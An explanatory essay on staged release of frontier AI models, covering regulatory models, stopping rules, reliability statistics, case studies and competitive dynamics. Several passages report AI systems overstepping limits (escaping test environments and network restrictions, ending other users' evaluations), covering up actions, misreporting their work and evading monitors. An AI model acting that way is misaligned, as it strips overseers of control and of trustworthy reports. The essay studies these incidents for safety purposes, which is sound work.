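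Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to limit the danger in any month and to prevent long delays. The limit is about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no advance may arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Under one policy that can keep both promises, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that used to take half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety.

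This policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, to 8%, from 75% at full speed. Customers lose an average of 13% of the value of five years of AI services, but they get no service at all for the first 30 months.

These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The 8% applies if research is 69% as productive as Gan's central figure, the lowest level at which the policy works. At the central figure, the risk is 2%, and a milder policy that reduces customers' five-year value by 4.1% would also keep both promises. If productivity is below 57% of the central figure, no policy can keep both. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any policy can.

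The central figure is also an estimate. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example supposes that a full-speed advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, and that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%. Gan calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that reduction. The fall from 75% to 8% therefore follows from the forecasters' opinions and is not evidence that those opinions are right. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

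The ceiling alone could falsely reassure a regulator, because danger just below it in each of 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy has a much lower total risk only because it keeps the danger far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Gan's model is about developing AI, but the distinction also applies to release. Each month in a stage keeps a flawed AI system in use for longer, so the developer has to learn or repair enough in that month to make up for the added exposure.

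### The case against delaying public release

Some opponents of delay believe that developers must release systems to learn what matters. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that serious risks exist but says that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Others point to the benefits lost through delay. Gans warns that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation, citing research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits in principle, but in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a six-month pause looked premature. They reasoned that stronger systems had not caused significant harm and that people had learned a great deal from them.

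*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, makes a different argument, based on concern about safety. Before a company releases a new model to the public, its staff normally use the model for AI research, including work on its successor. If the model has goals that its developers did not intend, or serves only a few people, it can pass this on to the successor. Once a model capable of seizing power is ready for public release, a safety check may come too late, because the model may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful model.

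Delaying only the public release does not affect this process, and it widens the gap between the models a company uses and the models everyone else knows about. Governments and the public then have less time to understand what is coming. Outside safety researchers work with weaker models, and power concentrates in the few organisations that have the strongest ones. When the company does release a model, the ability of publicly available AI jumps instead of rising gradually, and society is less prepared. The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. For models that could largely automate AI research, it suggests that companies reverse the usual order and release them to the public before using them for that research.

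This is also an objection to staged release, because the essay puts little value on access for selected partners. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24 and had not released to the public four months later. The same reasoning counts against laws that require extra work only before public release, and against liability for harm to outsiders, because both may delay public access without affecting what happens inside the company.

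The essay also gives reasons to delay public release. Delay probably reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists over weeks or months, although the effect over several years is unclear. Public release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train new models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Delaying public release may also be a first step towards slowing development itself.

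The strength of the argument depends on which harm is most pressing. In the cyberattacks that Anterola and colleagues modelled, wide access causes the damage, and restricting it for a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems. Restricting customers' access does nothing against a loss of control that begins inside the company. The essay does not measure how much outside scrutiny improves, or how much safer internal use becomes, when a company releases sooner.

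In the invented example, the argument means that holding is worth less than 0. If holding were worth −3 units, staging would remain better than holding until p reached 4.3%, instead of 3.1%. But the developer should subtract only the danger that release would remove, because a risk from internal use that is the same whether it holds, stages or releases doesn't affect the choice.

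## Designing and running the stages

To catch a flaw during a stage and withdraw the model in time, the developer has to plan the stage beforehand. The plan has to specify who gets the model, how much they can use it and for how long, what staff will measure, which results end the stage, how to cut off access, and who can order the cutoff.

### What to settle before a stage opens

The ideal first users would do little harm with the model, benefit a lot from it and teach the developer something. Few groups do all three. A company's own staff are easy to monitor but rarely try to abuse the product. Security firms gain more than most from a model that finds software flaws, but they are also unlikely to misuse it, so neither group reveals much about misuse. A developer can also restrict individual features instead of the whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

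The cap on use should limit permissions as well as the number of users, because one agent that can change a company's servers may do more harm than a thousand people asking questions. Each stage also needs a minimum number of uses, to provide evidence about the failure rate, and a minimum length, to give slow harms time to become visible.

Severe incidents are too rare for developers to measure only those, so they also need to count near misses, such as harmful actions that a filter blocked, and keep records long enough to find harm they overlooked. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A drawback is that customers in regulated industries may need to opt out of such storage.

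A stopping rule is a condition under which the developer halts or reverses a stage. It has to be written before any incident occurs, because staff who want to launch can nearly always find a reason why a particular incident shouldn't count. One confirmed severe incident should be enough to halt the stage. The rule should also set a threshold for the number of near misses. Suppose near misses occur independently, on average once a week with a sound model and four times a week with a flawed one.

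| Halt if one week brings at least | Chance of halting a sound model that week | Chance of halting a flawed model that week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 near misses | 8% | 76% |
| 5 near misses | 0.4% | 37% |

With a limit of three, the developer interrupts a sound model about once every 12 weeks, which is tolerable if an investigation takes a day. With a limit of five, false alarms almost disappear, but a flawed model will probably run for more than a week.

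The developer also has to be able to stop the model quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Control Room stops research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If it fails, the research systems block all requests to the models.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A faster switch would not have eliminated the time spent deciding. The person on duty should therefore have the authority to stop a stage alone. Restarting it should require senior approval, because a mistaken restart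 may do much more harm than the hours of lost service caused by a mistaken stop.

### What a clean stage proves about the next one

By the rule of three, n uses without an incident put a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the incident rate. If the next stage has 10n uses, a model at that bound would cause

10n × 3/n = 30 incidents.

The n cancels out, so by this measure a tenfold expansion is no safer after three million clean uses than after 3,000. A stopping rule should keep the actual number of incidents far below 30. If staff recognise half of all incidents and halt at the first one they recognise, an average of two will occur, plus any that happen while staff are deciding.

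The bound ignores whatever the developer knew before the stage. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses that knowledge. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence can support, for example 75% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

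Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts 75% of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000, because testing is slowest to expose a system that only barely misses the target. After n clean uses, confidence in the claim is

0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ÷ [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

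This comes to 88% after 10,000 clean uses and 98% after 30,000.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini applied conservative reasoning to staged use in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), with self-driving cars in mind. They ask how likely the next period of use is to be free of accidents. Each period without an accident raises that probability and so justifies a longer period next, a process they call confidence bootstrapping.

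In the invented example, the most pessimistic expert gives the model a 5% chance of a severe flaw. The calculation here assumes that a sound model never causes a severe incident and that nobody knows how often a flawed one does. Of 1,000 models like this, 950 are sound and 50 are flawed, so the chance of an incident in the first stage is at most 5%. In a second stage of the same size, the risk is highest if a flawed model has about a 50% chance of causing an incident in each stage. About 25 flawed models then pass the first stage, and 12 or 13 of those cause an incident in the second, which is 1.3% of the 975 models that reached it. The second-stage risk is lower if the flaw causes incidents more often, because it would usually have shown up in the first stage, or less often, because it would usually stay hidden through the second.

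| Next stage, relative to all uses so far | Incidents the 95% bound allows | Highest chance of any incident, starting from a 5% chance of a flaw | Stages from 3,000 uses to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 1.3% | 19 |
| 10 times as large | 30 | 3.6% | 6 |
| 100 times as large | 300 | 4.7% | 3 |

The figure of 30 incidents is for a model at the upper bound, whereas the 3.6% also reflects the 95% chance that the model is sound. Smaller stages do not fix a flawed model, so the chance of an incident over the whole release can still reach 5%, but the first one is likely to happen while fewer people are using the model.

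These results depend on strong assumptions. The initial 95% must come from evidence gathered before the release. Every use must carry the same risk in every stage, uses must be independent, staff must recognise every incident, and the model must not change. A sound model may also fail occasionally. If it fails once in a billion uses, a stage of 30 million uses adds about three percentage points to the chance of an incident.

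### When more clean uses lower confidence

Salako and Zhao drop the assumption that failures are independent and model separately the probability that one failure directly follows another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure probability, failures come in bursts and a long run without failures is weaker evidence of safety. If an assessor suspects this even slightly, their confidence rises with the first failure-free uses and later falls.

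A few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than none would. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million, so if the record shows no failures, the tests may have been too easy or the monitor may be missing failures. However, each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed, especially if failures come one after another.

For a system simple enough to be fault-free, such as some reactor protection software, confidence can stop rising but does not fall. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor starts out 70% confident that there are no faults. If the assessor also has a 10% suspicion that failures come in bursts, confidence cannot exceed about 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%, however long testing lasts. Nobody can plausibly call a frontier model fault-free, so its developer should expect confidence to rise and then fall.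 The developer can reduce the doubt by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many its staff catch.

Developers also change models between stages. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work by Littlewood and colleagues in which an old system's record counts in favour of a new one if there is separate evidence that the new one is no worse. OpenAI looked for such evidence before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

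That comparison is reliable only if the monitor catches a similar share of each model's misbehaviour. The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so a lower catch rate probably does not explain the whole difference. Comparing flag counts still requires an estimate of the catch rate for each model.

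### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It published a version with 124 million parameters but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

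The stages gave researchers nine months to study the model and work on detecting its output. But OpenAI released each version as downloadable weights, so it could stop further releases but not withdraw earlier ones. The lack of known misuse of one version was also weak evidence that the next would not be misused, because the next would write more convincingly.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic added a stage to its process for Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including a replay of a week of real internal coding requests. The group found no coherent harmful goals, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

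Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version broke out of a test environment, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When asked to end one evaluation, another version also ended every other user's evaluations.

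A longer review would have helped, but probably not enough. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a single cover-up. Anthropic also found it hard to simulate the very long sessions in which the problems arose. It changed the model's training in response and says the final version is much better, though still sometimes reckless.

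On April 7, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos, mainly because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Its scaling policy did not require this decision. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model and then aim for wide release, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

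CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reported that the group had grown to about 200 organisations by June. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), a company executive attributed the timing of the release to greater confidence in the safeguards. CNA noted that wider access could also help the company grow as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

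The restricted stage could provide little of that confidence. Its users worked with an earlier model, and they didn't need to get past the filters that Fable 5 would depend on because they had permission to use the model for security research. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because of the Amazon researchers' bypass. It has kept the two levels of access. In September it released one new model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, who get safeguards suited to security and biology work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

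### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on September 28, the day before its developer conference. In some tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and had tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

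The model also gave up less readily when a task became difficult, and Mint describes the decision as a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. A developer that measured only completed tasks would have counted the persistence as progress. As with GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate, OpenAI did not publish a numerical threshold for these behaviours. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17.

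The next day, OpenAI described how a model moves through three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model on isolated machines with no live internet access. In internal deployment, staff use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI conducts a safety review before each move and relies on different protections at each stage. During training, the company cannot yet trust the model's behaviour, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

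Risk rises when staff start to use the model, because they can connect it to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal systems, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Safety then depends more on the model's own training and the controls around it. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before any internal use. The first stage also carries risk, since the September 20 escape happened during training. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days afterwards.

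OpenAI's description does not specify who approves each step. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit it to reviewing every one. A stage review protects against commercial pressure only if someone outside the product team has to approve the step.

### How staging goes wrong

Early users may be less likely than later ones to attack the system. Suppose one in 100,000 uses comes from an attacker while users are vetted, and one in 1,000 after public release. A million vetted uses would then include ten attacks, the same number as 10,000 public uses. A jump in the share of blocked or flagged requests when access widens is a warning sign of this difference. Admitting a small random sample of the public first would reveal it at less risk.

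Some harm comes to light only after a stage has ended. If incidents take eight weeks to discover on average, with widely varying delays, developers will have found only about 21% of a four-week stage's incidents by its last day. Waiting another eight weeks before expanding would raise that to about 71%. Developers can check whether they waited long enough by recording when each incident happened as well as when they found it. If they keep finding incidents from the previous stage during the next one, they expanded too early.

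Repeated reviews can also let a bad model through. Suppose a model that is too dangerous has a 5% chance of passing a weekly review by luck, each review uses new data, and managers expand access after the first pass. Over ten reviews, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Cutting the chance of a lucky pass to 0.5% per review would keep that chance below 5%. Several failures followed by one pass, with no repair in between, should make a reader suspicious.

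A launch date can turn a stage into a waiting period that ends on schedule, even if there have been fewer uses than planned or incidents are still under investigation. The decision to give up the October date for GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can avoid this mistake even when the product is nearly ready, though doing so is harder when customers have been promised a date.

Companies have also treated internal use as risk-free. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early Mythos versions were when it first gave them to staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that internal tests often use versions without the safeguards on public products, and that a malicious employee could misuse them. An internal stage can therefore carry high risk even with few users. A developer that has a stopping rule for customers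 but none for its own staff is overlooking this risk.

A developer cannot recall weights after making them downloadable, whatever its stopping rule. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model in 2025, The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A developer can run stages on its own servers before release, but users can later remove the safeguards used in those stages. The developer therefore also needs to test the model without safeguards, in a closed environment, before publishing the weights.

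## How competitors change the decision

In the invented example, holding the model prevents the 1,000 units of harm that a flawed one would cause. If a rival is about to release a model with the same flaw, holding may prevent none of that harm. Competition also pressures every developer to move faster and lets the least careful one decide what the public is exposed to.

### Marginal risk with a rival

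Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, depends on what rivals would do without it. Suppose that if the developer holds its model, a rival will release an equally flawed one with probability one half and cause the same harm. A general release then adds an expected 500 units of harm if the model is flawed, and the break-even probability is

10 ÷ (10 + 500) = 1.96%,

up from 0.99%. If staging is possible, both of its cut-offs roughly double too. General release is best below 0.53% instead of 0.27%, and holding is best only above 6.0% instead of 3.1%. The most pessimistic expert, who puts p at 5%, would now stage the release.

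This calculation halves the harm but counts the benefit in full. If the rival's model would also give users the same benefit when it is sound, the developer's release adds only 5 units of expected benefit, and the break-even probability is 5 ÷ (5 + 500) = 0.99%, the same as the original figure. The higher figure is correct only if users gain as much from a second model as from the first. A company that counts its own revenue will still be tempted to use the higher figure, because it loses the revenue from customers who go to the rival.

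The one half must also be the probability that the rival releases if the developer holds. Companies often hurry to match a competitor's launch, so what rivals did after earlier launches is poor evidence of what they would do without one. If the rival would release six months later, defenders would have six more months to prepare, so the harm would not be the same.

### When every developer reasons this way

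Suppose two developers have models with the same flaw, each puts p at 1.5%, and each can only hold or make a general release. Each would hold if it were the only developer, but both release if each thinks the other has an even chance of releasing. Assume the second model adds neither benefit nor harm. The expected result for the world is 0.985 × 10 − 0.015 × 1,000 = −5.15 units, compared with 0 if both had held. Each developer was right to fear the other's release, but only because the other was making the same calculation. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

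The result also depends on the developer's guess about how likely a rival is to release, which nobody can check. Release looks worthwhile if that likelihood exceeds 34% when p = 1.5%, or 81% when p = 5%. A developer that wants to launch can therefore justify it by making a high enough guess.

The essay *Marginal risk is BS* dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares a developer to a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would accept that risk just because other laboratories were equally careless.

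Defenders reasonably reply that harm that will happen whatever the developer does is no reason to choose one option over another, and that a developer that ignores this may give up real benefits without protecting anyone. One commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The author responds with an example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so one developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each developer's marginal risk can therefore shrink as the total risk grows.

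When a developer compares its options, it should count what a rival would do under each one, provided it estimates the rival's behaviour honestly. This comparison cannot show that the resulting risk is acceptable, so the developer also needs an absolute limit on risk.

### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

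| Company | Provision in force in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
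| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the October 2024 version was much broader, although Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it. The company has since rewritten the policy, and the July 2026 version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

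OpenAI attaches more conditions than the others. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weaker than it looks, because a company can meet it by being only slightly more protective than its least careful competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

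Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such conditions. A company has trouble measuring its own model's abilities, let alone a rival's, and rivals keep many safeguards secret. Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people are exposed. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the chance of at least one escape to nearly 2%.

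Standards could fall quickly because of a single careless company, or they could slip gradually. If each new release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6, even though each increase looks small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that companies could collectively weaken their standards. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Frontier AI companies have no such agreed baseline.

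Lowering safeguards may also create legal liability. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having several developers is dangerous even if none of them lowers its standards. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. If five developers have models with the same flaw, and each wrongly clears its model with probability 0.1, independently, the chance that at least one does is

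1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of releasing a system by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. If they all relied on the same test and always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%, but a mistake would lead all ten to release at once.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that actors in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. One way to do this is to share evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. This takes time, and the evidence may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

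A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe if its decision were the one that mattered. Suppose p starts at 5%, and developers clear a sound model with probability 0.9. After clearing its own model, a developer puts the chance of the flaw at 0.6%. But its release exposes the public to the flaw only if the other four have held. If they held because their tests indicated the flaw, the chance that it is real is about 97%. Rivals may have held for unrelated reasons, though, such as an unfinished product, which would make this inference badly wrong.

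The third approach is to defer to a vote or an institution such as a regulator. The table assumes that five developers judge the same model and that each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is flawed or sound.

| Release requires approval from | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Chance of holding back a sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
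| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every developer a veto therefore reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic one now decides. A majority vote keeps both kinds of error below 1%, but it would let companies block a competitor's product, and it does not help if most of them share the same mistaken belief.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first transformative AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

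Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − d to overtake, so winning is worth at most s − d to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore overtake if s is greater than d ÷ e. The leader can choose full safety and stay ahead if d is at least e. Otherwise, the highest safety level that keeps it ahead is d ÷ e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

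Competing teams can be safer when they know less about their capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%. Its expected payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.49, so both teams choose full safety and no disaster occurs. If both teams know both capabilities, a leader that is ahead by less than 1 has to cut safety, and the average chance of disaster is 42%. Information is harmful here because teams learn when the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide it.

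Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Their model assumes that only one team wins and that the trade-off between speed and safety is known. Several companies sell comparable AI systems in 2026, so the model describes a possible final race better than an ordinary product launch.

### The suicide region

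A common hope is that developers will stop racing once the possible disaster is large enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this can fail. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D,

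where V is the value of the technology, S the share that goes to the second player, π the probability that the AI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deployment. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S) × π], however large D is.

With invented values of S = 0, π = 0.9, I = 10 and D = 1,000, a player prefers to go first once V exceeds 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 122. Tan calls the range between those figures the suicide region. At V = 50, going first is worth −65 and going second is worth −100, so both players rush to deploy even though each expects a bad result. If D rises to 10,000, the region extends from 11 to 1,122.

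A player who believes it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the probabilities of safe deployment that the player assigns to itself and to its rival. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, the premium is 50 units, and the player in the example would rather deploy a worthless system than let the rival go first.

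The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes a rival is certain to deploy if the developer waits, which sets the chance of the rival's release to 1 in the marginal-risk calculation. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 and deploying at V = 50 is worse. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that the model describes players who have not yet started racing.

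Tan proposes two remedies. The first is liability, which closes the region if the player that causes a catastrophe owes 2D, the loss to both players. No court could collect after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that the threat would still deter unsafe deployment. The other is to share the prize, which closes the region in the example if the second player is guaranteed about 48% of the value. Someone would have to enforce that transfer against a winner assumed to dominate everyone else, and the transfer would also weaken the incentive to develop useful technology.

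Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is some evidence against this, but it is weak evidence about the race in Tan's model, because a two-week pause does little to set a company back if the race isn't winner-takes-all. Fortune (2026) described it as the company's first pause of any part of its AI development over safety concerns, although OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

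### Adversarial risk analysis

To use this in a real decision, the developer needs a probability that its rival will release. Game theory usually looks for strategies that are best responses to one another, which often requires each side to know a lot about the other's aims. Adversarial risk analysis does not require this knowledge. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how an analyst states beliefs about an opponent's aims, abilities and reasoning, solves the decision from the opponent's side, and obtains a probability for each action the opponent might take.

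Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to put the chance of a flaw at 0.5%, 2% or 6%. It also thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival counts the full 1,000 units of harm, and a 60% chance that it counts only 200 that would fall on its own business. With a benefit of 10, a rival that counts everything releases only at 0.5%, and one that counts 200 releases at 0.5% or 2%. The probability of release is

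0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 53%,

which is close to the one half assumed earlier. If a new law made the rival liable for all the harm, the figure would fall to 33%, and the developer's own break-even probability would drop from 2.1% to 1.5%.

*An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the timing of AI releases. The players are producers and buyers. The developer is uncertain about how many faults remain in its system, what those faults and further work will cost, and what its competitors will do. Earlier work by Ruggeri and Soyer (2017), *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing*, had weighed testing costs against the costs of failure and the software's reliability at release. The 2025 paper gives a general procedure for choosing when to release, illustrates it with an example, and extends it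 to several producers and buyers. It does not show that competition always favours an earlier or a later date.

A frontier developer would have to account for people who could be harmed by the product even though they neither make nor buy it. It would also have to decide how far to follow the rival's reasoning, since the rival may be modelling the developer in the same way. But the method lets colleagues challenge each belief about the rival separately instead of arguing over a single guess.

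### What one developer can do

A developer can make a conditional commitment, a public promise to act in a certain way as long as others do. Suppose the two developers in the example at p = 1.5% each promise to hold while the other holds. If each trusts the other enough to put the chance of the other releasing below 34%, both hold and avoid the expected loss of 5.15 units. Each must be able to check what the other is doing, and the promise should state when it ends, much as Gan's model limits delay to a year so that a rival cannot overtake.

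Most existing company clauses allow weaker safeguards when a rival is careless but do not promise stronger ones when it is careful. Mengesha welcomes the openness of Anthropic's earlier clause but points out that it relaxed commitments without improving protection. He proposes that companies put up bonds that they would forfeit if they broke their promises. The bonds would tie up money, and published promises would limit a company's freedom to change course, which is one reason companies prefer vague ones.

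Developers can also reduce the unilateralist's curse by sharing test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result is a reason to choose carefully what to share. A warning about a flaw helps others avoid it, but news that a rival is only weeks behind may encourage everyone to cut testing.

Cooperation of this kind carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public calls by the companies' leaders for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

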